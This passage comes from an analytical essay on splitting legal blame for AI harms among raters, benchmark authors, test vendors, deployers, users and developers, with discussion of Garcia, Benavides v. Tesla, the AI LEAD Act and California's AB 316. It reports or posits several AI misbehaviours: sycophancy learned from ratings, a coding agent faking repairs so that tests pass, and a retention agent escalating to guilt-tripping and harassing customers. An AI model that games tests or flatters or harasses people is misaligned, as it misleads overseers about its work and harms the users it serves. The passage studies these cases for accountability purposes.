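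The team then used 266 common misconceptions to test the reward model that had helped train Claude 2. A user stated each misconception and asked for a comment. The reward model scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that also explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still won 45% of the time. Crowdworkers who judged the same kind of pair also tended to prefer the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Their task was unusually hard because the researchers had picked each agreeing answer from 4,096 attempts for its high score, and the crowdworkers could not look anything up.

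Replacing people with an AI judge may strengthen the preference for agreeable answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared human preferences with those of four reward models and several language models acting as judges. The reward models favored agreeable answers about as much as people did, while the AI judges favored them more.

An agreeable answer can also be the right one, because users are often correct. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) adds that research on sycophancy does not evaluate how people perceive the answers, so a rater who chose the "sycophantic" answer may have seen it as merely polite.

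Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) dealt with part of this problem in *From Preference Data to Personalization* by judging whether each user's claim deserved agreement. They used an AI grader to examine 41,783 items from three human preference datasets, including HH-RLHF, the Anthropic data that Sharma and colleagues had used.

| Dataset | Who chose | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
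|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers picking the more helpful answer | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public site that compares models | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Much of this preference was harmless, because raters often rewarded agreement with users who were right. The datasets differed most when users were wrong about a moral or personal matter. In those cases, the more agreeable answer's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but in Community Alignment it lost slightly more often than it won. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference depends on who is asked, what examples they see and what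 kind of judgement the developer requests. They did not vary these factors one at a time, so their figures can't show how much improving the instructions alone would help.

Ratings are also only one possible source of the habit. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured 13 checkpoints from five families of open models. Models that had not yet reached the later stages of training largely lacked the habit of dropping a stated answer when the user objected, while every model that had been through those stages had it. But those stages include imitating example answers as well as learning from preferences, and Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in Claude 2 before its reinforcement learning. Whoever wrote or selected the example answers may therefore deserve some of the blame that usually goes to raters.

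### How a slight preference becomes a strong habit

Reward models commonly turn comparisons into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula:

chance that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. If 55% of raters prefer a flattering answer to a candid one, the formula scores the flattering answer higher by ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.20. The idealised training described earlier then multiplies the odds of flattery by e^(0.20β), where β is how strongly the developer trains towards high scores.

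Suppose the starting model flatters users in 20% of its answers. After training, it flatters them in 23% with β at 1, 41% with β at 5, and 65% with β at 10. The raters gave the same ratings each time, and only the developer's choice of β differed.

Shapira and colleagues prove a more general version of this result. They identify the form of rater bias that makes a reward model favour agreement over correctness, and in their experiments, the reward model's bias predicted which way the trained model would drift. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) starts from the same premise, that a reward model can learn its raters' biases and training can then amplify them.

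A grader designer can also reduce a known bias in ways that individual raters cannot. Sharma and colleagues made Claude 2's reward model less favourable to sycophancy by adding a request for truthful answers to the conversations it scored, which required no new ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest checking which kinds of claim attract a preference for agreement, and rebalancing the data before training.

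Sometimes there are no human raters to blame. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write scoring instructions that emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy, then trained a small model against them. After 1,000 steps, it agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than a model trained on instructions that played those values down. The team had picked values likely to have this effect; randomly chosen values sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it. Still, where a developer grades this way, whoever approved the instructions is responsible for the preferences in them.

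### Can a rater who followed the guidelines be at fault?

A rater who is asked which answer they prefer and picks the flattering one has done the job properly. The mistake, if there was one, was treating what people like as a measure of what is good for them. A rater who was told to check the facts, and had the time and tools to do so, is more at fault for skipping the check. A rater who had to work without internet access, like the crowdworkers in the misconception test, could fairly blame whoever set the conditions.

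Even a careless rater rarely causes a particular injury. Suppose the reward model in the example above learned from 50,000 comparisons, and one rater carelessly chose the flattering answer in all 250 of theirs. If that rater had chosen the candid answer every time, flattering answers would have won 54.5% of all comparisons instead of 55%. With β at 10, the trained model would have flattered users in about 60% of its answers instead of 65%, so a flattering answer picked at random would very probably have appeared anyway.

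Every rater could make the same argument, although together they produced the preference. It makes more sense to examine the firm that organised them, since it chose the raters, wrote or accepted the guidelines, set the pay and saw how often raters disagreed. The firm would deserve a substantial share of the blame if it had, for example, sold chatbot-written ratings as human judgements. If it passed on honest ratings with an accurate account of how it collected them, its share should be small or nothing.

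Users who click a thumbs-up, as they did before the GPT-4o update, deserve even less blame. They have no guidelines to break, and a click records a passing reaction to one answer. If a developer treats that click as a judgment of accuracy, the mistake is the developer's. The exception would be a group that deliberately flooded a rating system to corrupt a model, because its members would have intended the distortion. A court could treat them much as it treats other saboteurs.

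### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Benchmark authors can encourage a harmful habit without preferring it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) examine why models keep confidently stating plausible falsehoods. In one example, they asked an open model to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew the date. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

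Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A model that is 60% sure of an answer can expect 0.6 points from guessing and nothing from abstaining. It should therefore guess, and the same is true at 5%. Now suppose the benchmark deducts 3 points for each wrong answer. The guess is worth

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6

so abstaining is better. In general, if p is the chance of being right and k is the penalty for an error, a guess beats abstaining when

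p − k(1 − p) > 0, which means p > k / (1 + k).

A benchmark author who wants models to answer only above some level of confidence t can turn this round and set the penalty at t / (1 − t). For a threshold of 75% the penalty is 3. (The paper prints 2 for this case, which does not match its own formula.)

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Value of a guess at 60% confidence | At 80% | At 95% | Guessing pays above |
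|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 50% |
| 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 75% |
| 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 90% |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its instructions could still rank such an admission below a fair answer with made-up content. On SWE-bench, one of the nine, a coding agent that reports it cannot fix a fault gets the same score as one that submits a broken patch. Human ratings can also discourage admitting ignorance, since raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025).

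The argument can only partly explain any particular falsehood. Kalai and colleagues show that the first stage of training produces errors even when every sentence in the training text is true. If a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear only once, a model at that stage should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Right-or-wrong scoring helps to explain why later training fails to remove such errors. But a benchmark's scoring can affect a model only if a developer decides to train on the benchmark or something similar, or to choose between versions of the model by their scores.

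Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, which chooses its own training rewards. OpenAI could penalise wrong answers in training regardless of how public leaderboards score them, and accept lower scores on those leaderboards. The paper is persuasive about the pressure on the industry as a whole, but it is a much weaker defence for one developer.

### What a benchmark author owes

A researcher who publishes a benchmark to measure how often models are right is not at fault merely because a company later trains a model to pass it. The researcher has no contract with the company's customers and usually cannot stop the training. A court might also treat a published benchmark more like a book than a product, which would make strict liability unlikely.

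Benchmark authors arguably bear some responsibility because a better scoring rule takes little work to add. Kalai and colleagues propose adding a sentence to each question that states the penalty for a wrong answer and the confidence a model needs before answering. Since they published this in September 2025, it has been harder for a benchmark author who ignores the problem to claim not to have known about it.

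No single penalty for wrong answers suits every use, because a wrong dose could kill someone and a wrong guess in a pub quiz does no harm. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would reflect the likely harm, but call this impractical because the harm depends on the application and its users. A company building a medical assistant knows its application and users far better than the author of a general science test does, so it should choose the penalty for its own training.

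The benchmark author's responsibility is narrower. It covers the accuracy of the answer key, honesty about what the score leaves out, and disclosure of any shortcut the author knows about. Authors whose tasks involve dangerous skills may have further responsibilities, a question that also arises for ExploitGym, the benchmark involved in the Hugging Face break-in.

### The rule for component suppliers

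American courts have a rule for businesses that supply part of someone else's product, and it offers a useful model for data and test environments. It comes from section 5 of the Third Restatement, which the Tennessee Supreme Court adopted in *Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001). Under this section, as the law firm Thompson Coe's *Component Suppliers* explains, a supplier of parts or raw materials can be liable in two situations:

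- The component is itself defective, and the defect causes the harm.
- The supplier substantially participates in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm.

Otherwise, the seller of a sound component is generally not liable for the finished product and need not warn about its dangers, according to an article published by The Florida Bar. The US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit describes a case over deaths linked to a generator, in which the trial judge found that the engine's maker owed the victims no duty. The rule exists because some makers of general-purpose parts would find the business not worth the cost if they had to study every product that might contain their parts.

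Courts seldom hold suppliers of raw materials liable, but a supplier of a contaminated ingredient can be an exception. In Fischer's (2002) example, the supplier of raw coffee beans tainted with arsenic would be liable for the poisoning. Data that someone has secretly altered to make a model unsafe would be a fair equivalent.

Suppliers can occasionally owe a warning about a part made by someone else. Faegre Drinker's *A Component Part Supplier's Duty to Warn* discusses a 2019 Supreme Court decision about pumps, blowers and turbines that needed asbestos parts or insulation to work. Under the rule the court created for maritime cases, a manufacturer must warn if its product requires a part that it has reason to know is dangerous and users are unlikely to realise the danger. A vendor whose environment worked only with a scoring method it knew to be unsafe would be in a similar position, but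 a court hearing a non-maritime case would not have to follow that rule.

### A flawed test environment

Suppose a vendor sold the firm in the coding example an environment whose tests accept stored answers. The firm bought the environment to tell real repairs from fake ones, and it cannot, so it is defective in the ordinary sense. If the vendor had included hidden tests that caught 40% of the test-only patches, training would have favoured real repairs. A plaintiff could offer those hidden tests as the reasonable alternative design.

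The vendor could reply that no test suite is perfect. Rajan's audit found apparent wrong fixes among patches that had passed, so a buyer should expect some wrong fixes to pass. A jury would have to decide how many are too many, and whether this fault was easy to find.

The vendor's share of the blame is smaller if it built the environment for programming puzzles, where returning a fixed answer hurts nobody, and described it that way. A firm that used it to train an agent for payment systems would have misused an environment that was sound for its stated purpose.

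A test environment may well not be a component, either. Arsenic in coffee beans reaches the person who drinks the coffee, whereas the environment stays with the developer and only its influence on the weights reaches the customer. It is more like a faulty gauge in a factory than a part of the finished machine. Training data is closer to an ingredient, since the software adjusts the weights to fit it. If a court declined to treat the environment as a component, the injured person would have to prove that the vendor had been negligent. The vendor's knowledge and involvement would still affect its share.

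### *Garcia* and the claims against Google

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the leading example of a plaintiff applying the component rule to a chatbot. Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, in April 2023. He died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google.

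The founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had developed a conversational model called LaMDA at Google. According to the complaint, Google declined to release it in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies, and the founders left to start their own company. Google began supplying the company with cloud computing in May 2023. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in August 2024 Google licensed the company's technology in a deal worth $2.7 billion and rehired both founders.

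In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the Character Technologies app. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida refused to dismiss the claims against Google. Her order distinguishes making technology public from supplying a component, which would matter to benchmark authors. Google would not have supplied a component if Character Technologies had merely used technology like LaMDA that Google had made public. But Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and that the underlying model had been invented and initially built at Google.

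Conway also found enough in the complaint to suggest that Google had substantially participated in the integration, because its specialised chips and cloud services were allegedly necessary to the product. This part of the reasoning seems less secure, because a supplier can be necessary to a product without helping to design it, as the chatbot's electricity supplier was. Conway herself contrasted an earlier case in which a manufacturer designed car seats with the carmaker and the court found that this was not substantial participation. By that standard, a vendor that builds a test environment to a developer's order would not automatically share responsibility for how the developer uses it.

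The judge also allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted wrongdoing. Such a claim requires actual knowledge of the wrong and substantial help in committing it, so a supplier that merely should have known is not liable on this basis. Garcia alleged that Google employees had researched the dangers of its models and that Google had tailored its services to the startup's needs. A data vendor could face a similar claim if it knew that a customer's agent was learning to fake repairs in its environment and kept adapting the environment for that customer.

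Conway had to take the allegations as true, but Google disputed them. Its spokesperson told reporters the two companies were entirely separate and that Google had not created, designed or managed any part of the app, according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit* (2025). No court tested either account. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle *Garcia* and several similar suits. Nolan reports that they did not disclose the terms and that the filings contained no admission of liability. The court dismissed *Garcia* and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or ask to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The settlement therefore gives no guidance on what percentage a supplier should bear.

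On 12 October 2026, Character.AI announced that it had filed for bankruptcy to arrange a sale. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) cites "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and says the platform will close if no suitable buyer appears. Anyone with an unpaid claim against such a company may recover little, which gives plaintiffs much more reason to sue a solvent supplier. The supplier's solvency has no bearing on how much of the harm was its fault.

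### What raises or lowers a supplier's share

Blame usually depends most on who controlled the specification. When a developer writes the rating guidelines or dictates what the tests must check, a supplier that follows them carefully has a good defence, unless the flaw was so obvious that the supplier should have objected. The supplier's share rises when it made those choices itself, especially if it kept the tests secret and the developer could not inspect them. A developer that could have inspected them but didn't should keep much of the blame.

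A supplier's share also depends on what it knew about how its work was being used, and when it found out. A benchmark author who hears that strangers are training on a public test can do little about it, but a vendor that receives the training logs can see where its tests are failing and repair them. If another customer reported the stored-answer trick in March and the vendor sold the same environment in June, the vendor is far more to blame than if the first report came after the payments had gone astray.

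A vendor's warning is useful if it is specific and reaches someone who can act on it. "These tests accept stored answers, so add hidden tests before training" gives the developer a precaution, and a developer that ignored it would deserve most of the blame. A general statement that the tests may be incomplete adds nothing to what any competent developer knows. Even a specific warning may not excuse a vendor that could have fixed the fault in an afternoon. A contract can make the developer reimburse the vendor for damages, but an injured person who never signed it keeps their rights.

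## Assigning a share to deployers and users

A developer that trained a bad habit into a model may still be at fault when someone else used the model badly, because deployers and users can add to a harm that began in training. Their share of the blame depends mostly on what they controlled and what they could have known.

### What a deployer decides

The deployer of an agent chooses its objectives, system prompt and tools, and runs the software around it. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Owns This Agent?* that the company hosting the model sees only the text going in and out. They describe well-meaning deployers who cause harm with an overbroad objective, a faulty stopping rule or misconfigured tools. Deployers can make these mistakes even with a good model, though a bad model makes the damage worse.

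Choosing the model is seldom careless in itself. A company that picks a popular model with no reported problems has no reason to suspect that it flatters users. The choice is much harder to excuse if the company had read that the model manipulated people in tests.

A deployer that gives an agent overly broad permissions can be more at fault even if it knew nothing about the tendency, because tighter permissions limit the damage from any cause. For example, a limit of two messages per customer prevents an agent from sending forty. A deployer that leaves a safeguard off, as OpenAI did in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in, needs a good reason. Monitoring is also mainly the deployer's responsibility, since the hosting company cannot see what the agent does in the outside world.

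A deployer most clearly deserves added blame when it responds slowly to a complaint. Suppose an agent harasses 40 customers before the first one complains, and another 300 during the month the deployer takes to read the complaint. Training may have caused the behavior in all 340 cases, but the deployer could have prevented 300 of them by switching the agent off when the complaint arrived, which required no technical knowledge.

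Sometimes the victim does not know whom to complain to. In an example from Chocron and colleagues, a price-monitoring agent overwhelms another company's service, and that company can see the traffic but not whose agent is sending it. The researchers propose planting a distinctive phrase, such as an unusual reference code, where the agent will read it. The hosting company can then search its logs for the phrase, find the account responsible, and warn or suspend the deployer. A deployer that carries on after a warning is plainly at fault, and a hosting company that finds the account and does nothing may be too.

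### A target is a second grader

Chocron and colleagues also describe a customer-retention agent whose deployer tells it to reduce cancellations. The agent finds that it keeps more customers by sending messages that make them feel guilty, and it escalates to harassment. The deployer chose what counted as success, as a grader designer does, although it never asked for harassment.

A deployer can do this by *fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model further on the deployer's own data or with the deployer's own reward. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, and the deployer then designs a grader in the ordinary sense. It may also have effects the deployer didn't intend. A company that trains a model on its pushiest sales conversations might find the model pushy about other things, as in the cases of emergent misalignment described earlier.

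Setting a target doesn't change the agent's weights, but the agent can still move towards whatever works if it sees the results of its messages, or if other software keeps the most successful ones. In a hypothetical version of the retention case, the agent tries three approaches. A plain offer keeps 20% of departing customers and draws complaints from 1%, a guilt-laden message keeps 26% and draws complaints from 6%, and repeated messages after a refusal keep 31% and draw complaints from 15%. The deployer scores each approach by the share of customers it keeps, minus k times the share who complain.

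| Cost of a complaint (k) | Plain offer | Guilt-laden message | Repeated messages | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.31 | Repeated messages |
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.16 | Guilt-laden message |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.01 | Plain offer |

The weight k is the number of retained customers that one complaint cancels out. A deployer that ignores complaints, so that k is zero, gets a script that harasses customers. When k is 1, the deployer still gets a script that makes customers feel guilty, and the plain offer scores highest only when k is above 1.2. A deployer may set k without writing down a formula. A manager who checks a chart of cancellations each week and keeps the script with the fewest has set k to zero, because the chart doesn't count complaints.

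### The same target with two different models

The deployer's share also depends on the model it started with. Suppose investigators run two models with and without the retention target and count harassing conversations per 10,000. The figures are again invented.

| | Told only to answer customers | Told to cut cancellations |
|---|---|---|
| Sound model | 1 | 40 |
| Model prone to manipulation | 30 | 200 |

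With the sound model, removing the target prevents 39 of the 40 harassing conversations, so the deployer might deserve about 90% of the blame. The developer would deserve the rest only if it had done something wrong itself, such as selling the model for retention work without testing it with a sales target.

If the model is prone to manipulation, removing the target prevents 170 of the 200, and substituting the sound model prevents 160. The deployer's target and the developer's training both pass the but-for test, so what each party knew is a better basis for dividing the blame than causation. If the developer knew that its grader rewarded manipulation but didn't disclose it, its share might be 60% or 70%. If it had published the problem and the deployer set the target anyway, the deployer might deserve the larger share.

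No formula converts the rates into these percentages. The rates mainly show that the deployer of the prone model cannot put all the blame on training, and that its developer cannot put it all on the target.

### What a deployer could have known

Developers usually publish documentation with their models, and some include failure rates. A deployer should multiply any such rate by its own volume. If the documentation for the prone model lists 30 harassing conversations per 10,000, a company that handles 50,000 conversations a month should expect 150 of them a month, so even the first is foreseeable.

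But that rate comes from the developer's test instructions. With the retention target, the same company would get 1,000 harassing conversations a month. Before launch, the deployer may be the only party that knows the target, so it is best placed to test the model with it.

Such a test can be cheap. Suppose the deployer of the sound model sets the target and reads 500 trial conversations. Its chance of seeing at least one case of harassment is

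1 − 0.996⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

A developer that reads 500 conversations without the target has only about a 5% chance. The trial can still miss an agent that escalates slowly, so a careful deployer would keep reading a sample of conversations after launch.

Courts would not expect a hairdresser to test a booking chatbot as thoroughly as a bank tests an agent that moves money. A deployer's knowledge also goes out of date when the developer changes the model, and a deployer cannot take precautions against a change it hasn't been told about. OpenAI, for example, did not proactively announce the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. But even a small deployer like the hairdresser can read complaints and notice when customers start making them.

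### Whether a warning moves the blame

A developer's warning to deployers that its model manipulates people has limited effect under American law. Under the Third Restatement, a warning is not a substitute for a reasonably safe design, partly because people may not receive or follow it. If the developer could have removed the tendency at modest cost by changing a reward, it is still at fault for leaving it in, and a deployer that ignored the warning is also at fault.

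A developer's warning shifts more of the blame to the deployer when the developer had no reasonable way to fix the problem and the deployer had an easy way to avoid it. "Do not give this model a sales target" meets both conditions if the developer has tried and failed to train the tendency out, but a page of general cautions does not.

Percentages can make a warning look more effective than it was. If a jury would have put all the blame on the developer, but finds a deployer equally careless for ignoring the warning, the developer's share falls to 50%. The developer's own conduct may be no better than before, but its share falls because the jury is now dividing 100% between two parties.

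Most developers cannot speak directly to deployers' users, so they depend on deployers to pass warnings on. Courts sometimes let a seller rely on an intermediary to do this when that reliance is reasonable. A deployer that receives a clear warning about flattery and leaves it out of its app should bear most of the blame for its users' not knowing about the problem.

### When users share the fault

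Under comparative fault, an injured user who was careless can lose part of an award. Reducing the award makes sense only for people who had some control over the risk. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) contrasts a driver who chooses to use an autonomous vehicle with a hospital patient who doesn't know that AI is involved in their care. The harassed customer is more like the patient, because they chose neither the agent nor its target.

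Users who did choose the system may have misused it. A misuse defence like OpenAI's in *Raine* is weaker if the misuse was foreseeable, but foreseeable misuse can still be careless. A jury can hold the manufacturer responsible for failing to allow for the misuse and also assign the user a share of the blame.

People often say that a user should have known better because a sensible person would have checked. With a sycophantic model, the user may have checked by asking the model. Suppose 70% of a user's beliefs about medicines are right. A reliable model agrees with 90% of the right beliefs and 10% of the wrong ones, so when it agrees, the chance that the belief is right is

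0.7 × 0.9 / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1) ≈ 95%

A sycophantic model agrees with 95% of a user's right beliefs and 70% of the wrong ones, so its agreement raises the chance that a belief is right only from 70% to 76%. A user who mistakes it for a model that isn't sycophantic is overconfident by almost 20 percentage points, and little in the conversation would reveal the mistake. Even the crowdworkers in Sharma and colleagues' misconception test sometimes fell for a persuasive falsehood.

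The argument for excusing users is weaker when someone got an honest answer and kept rephrasing the question until the model gave the answer they wanted. Professional knowledge also matters, since a pharmacist has less excuse than a patient for accepting a wrong dose. Courts usually compare a child's conduct with that of a reasonably careful child of the same age and experience, so a 14-year-old's trust in a chatbot would seldom justify reducing their damages by much.

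### *Benavides v. Tesla*

A Miami jury has divided fault between a careless user and the maker of an automated system. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home in Florida in a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that requires the driver's constant attention. He dropped his phone during a call and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour, 17 over the limit, and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

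Tesla instructed drivers to use Autopilot only on divided highways without stop signs or crossing traffic, but the software let McGee use it on a two-lane county road. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains that a driver who was repeatedly inattentive received a "strikeout", which disabled Autopilot until the driver put the car in park and then back into drive. McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, including one on the fatal journey. An expert for the plaintiffs believed a longer lockout would have prevented the crash.

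According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, the plaintiffs argued that the car lacked three features: a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. These concern limits, monitoring and hardware around the system, not how Tesla trained it, so the case is more useful for assigning blame over permissions and monitoring than over graders.

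In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensatory damages at about $129 million. Tesla owed a third of that, $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, as Virginia Business reported. McGee had already settled for an undisclosed sum. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, so Tesla owed about 74% of the total award despite having the smaller share of the fault.

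In a post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee alone had caused the crash. He had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control, and he admitted that he would not have crashed if he had paid attention. Tesla added that he had neither read nor followed its warnings, and that no car in 2019 could have prevented the consequences. Insurance Journal (2026) reported in February that Judge Beth Bloom had refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it.

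Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and no ruling was known by early December 2026. In a July brief, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times Tesla's compensatory share, or about $128 million (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business law firm, argued that the Constitution allows punitive damages no larger than that share, or about $43 million. It also cited a 2025 case in which a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages over Autopilot on facts the foundation considers similar. The punitive award therefore looks more vulnerable than the division of fault.

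The split does not set a standard for cases involving distracted users. In the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the plaintiff was a driver who had been drinking, and the jury found that Tesla bore no blame. Benavides and Angulo were bystanders who had done nothing wrong, and jurors may find it easier to blame a manufacturer when the damages will not go to a reckless user. Two verdicts are too few to show whether this explains the different outcomes.

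### The nearest human

People in McGee's position can become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that the human closest to an automated system often absorbs the blame for its failures, which protects the system and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of its examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots mishandled the aircraft. Automation had left them with less practice at the flying they suddenly had to do.

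Software companies can easily build the same arrangement. Suppose a firm requires an employee to approve every patch from its coding agent, and the agent produces 400 in an eight-hour shift, which leaves the reviewer 72 seconds for each. When a patch written only to pass the tests gets through, the firm can truthfully report that a person approved it, but it designed a job in which nobody could check the patches properly.

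The person closest to the failure may also lack the evidence to answer the accusation. In *Benavides*, Tesla denied having some of the crash data, which an outside researcher later retrieved. In October 2025, the judge penalised the company for what Electrek reports were deliberate violations.

But some operators are careless. McGee was speeding at night while looking for a phone, and calling him a crumple zone would not make that reasonable. Tesla's lawyers argue that almost any safety feature will embolden a few reckless drivers while protecting a much larger number of careful ones. If courts always blamed the designer instead of the operator, operators would have less reason to take care.

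A useful test is whether a careful person in the same job, with the same time and information, would probably have prevented the harm. McGee deserved a large share because a careful driver would have prevented it, while a careful reviewer with 72 seconds probably would not have. Either way, the designer may still be to blame. McGee's 23 strikeouts are strong evidence that he ignored warnings, but they are equally strong evidence that Tesla's system had detected an inattentive driver 23 times and let him start again.

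### How the AI LEAD Act would divide the duties

A small deployer can end up as the nearest party in much the same way, if a large developer uses its contracts to push liability onto its customers. The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill, would make unenforceable any contract term that unreasonably limits a developer's liability for harm. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced it on 29 September 2025, and BillTrack50's *US S2937* lists it as in committee since that day. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

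The bill puts most duties on developers. They would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and broken promises about a product. They would also be strictly liable for an unreasonably dangerous defect, even if someone had misused the product in a foreseeable way. The bill's definition of design covers training, the selection of training data and any "unexpected skills or behaviors". A developer could therefore hardly argue that an unintended reward hack fell outside the product's design. The bill also covers financial injury, so the customer whose payments went astray might have a claim.

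A deployer would be liable as a developer only if it made a *substantial modification* to the product or if its intentional misuse of the product caused the harm. A substantial modification is a deliberate change to the product's purpose, function or design that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated. The bill's definition of deployer includes people who use AI for their own purposes, so an ordinary user who deliberately misused a product could also be liable, but a careless one would not be.

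If the developer is in court and able to pay, the judge would have to dismiss, on request, any deployer outside those two situations. If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer could have to pay whatever the developer would have owed. A business that built its service on a failing startup's model might then have to pay for harm caused by a grader it had never seen, though it could try to recover the money from the developer. Where both contributed, the bill makes each "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm" its own conduct caused. The wording is confusing because joint and several liability normally means that any one party may have to pay for everything. A court would probably read it as limiting each party to its own portion.

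These rules give an odd result for the retention agent. If the developer sells its model for customer service, cutting cancellations is probably an intended use, which under the bill is neither a modification nor misuse. The deployer could then have the federal claim against it dismissed, although it chose the target and may have ignored complaints for a month. If the model was prone to manipulation, the customer could still recover from the developer. If the model was sound, the developer might not have done anything wrong, and the customer could be left with no federal claim against anyone.

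Fine-tuning raises a similar problem. A developer that offers a fine-tuning service has authorised its customers to use it, so a company that used the service to train a model to harass people could argue that it had made no substantial modification. The developer would reply that it had never authorised training of that kind.

State law would fill some of these gaps, since the U.S. Senate bill overrides it only where the two conflict and lets states provide stronger protection. A harassed customer could probably still sue the deployer for negligence in a state court, but would have to prove that the deployer was careless in setting the agent's target or in monitoring how the agent pursued it.

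## Deciding whether the model bears any blame

Assigning legal blame to the model doesn't help the injured person, even if the model wrote the fake repair or the harassing messages, because a model owns nothing and nobody can sue it. Suppose a jury assigned 50% of a $1 million loss to the developer, 20% to the deployer and 30% to the model, in a state where each party pays only its own share. The injured person would collect only $700,000 unless someone else were liable for the model's share.

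### California's AB 316

Air Canada has already tried to blame its chatbot. In 2022, the chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could book a full-fare flight for his grandmother's funeral and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount because he had not applied before flying, and it argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity". A tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and ordered Air Canada to pay him $812.02. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of a bill on defences that blame the AI, cites the case and reports no example of such a defence succeeding.

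California's legislature ruled the defence out anyway with AB 316, which the governor signed in October 2025. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, calls it a "simple but powerful guardrail" in her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). Under the law, now *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not assert that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

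The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology industry group, worried that courts would read the bill as excluding any evidence about the AI. The Senate amended it on 2 September 2025 to clarify the point, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025). Defendants keep every other defence and can present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of "any other person or entity".

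The firm that sold the coding agent therefore can't tell a jury that it owes nothing because the agent decided by itself to fake the repair. It can still argue that a network fault misdirected the payments, that no careful firm would have foreseen the faked repair, or that the customer's engineers had switched off an alarm. The argument about foreseeability comes close to the barred one, since unpredictability is much of what people mean by autonomy. The difference is that a jury deciding what was foreseeable looks at what the firm knew and tested. A defendant might also claim that the model is itself an "entity" with a share of the fault, but a court would probably reject this because it is the barred defence under another name.

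Under AB 316, plaintiffs still have to prove every element of their claims, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee points out. The law therefore does not make a company liable for everything its model does.

### Agents without intentions

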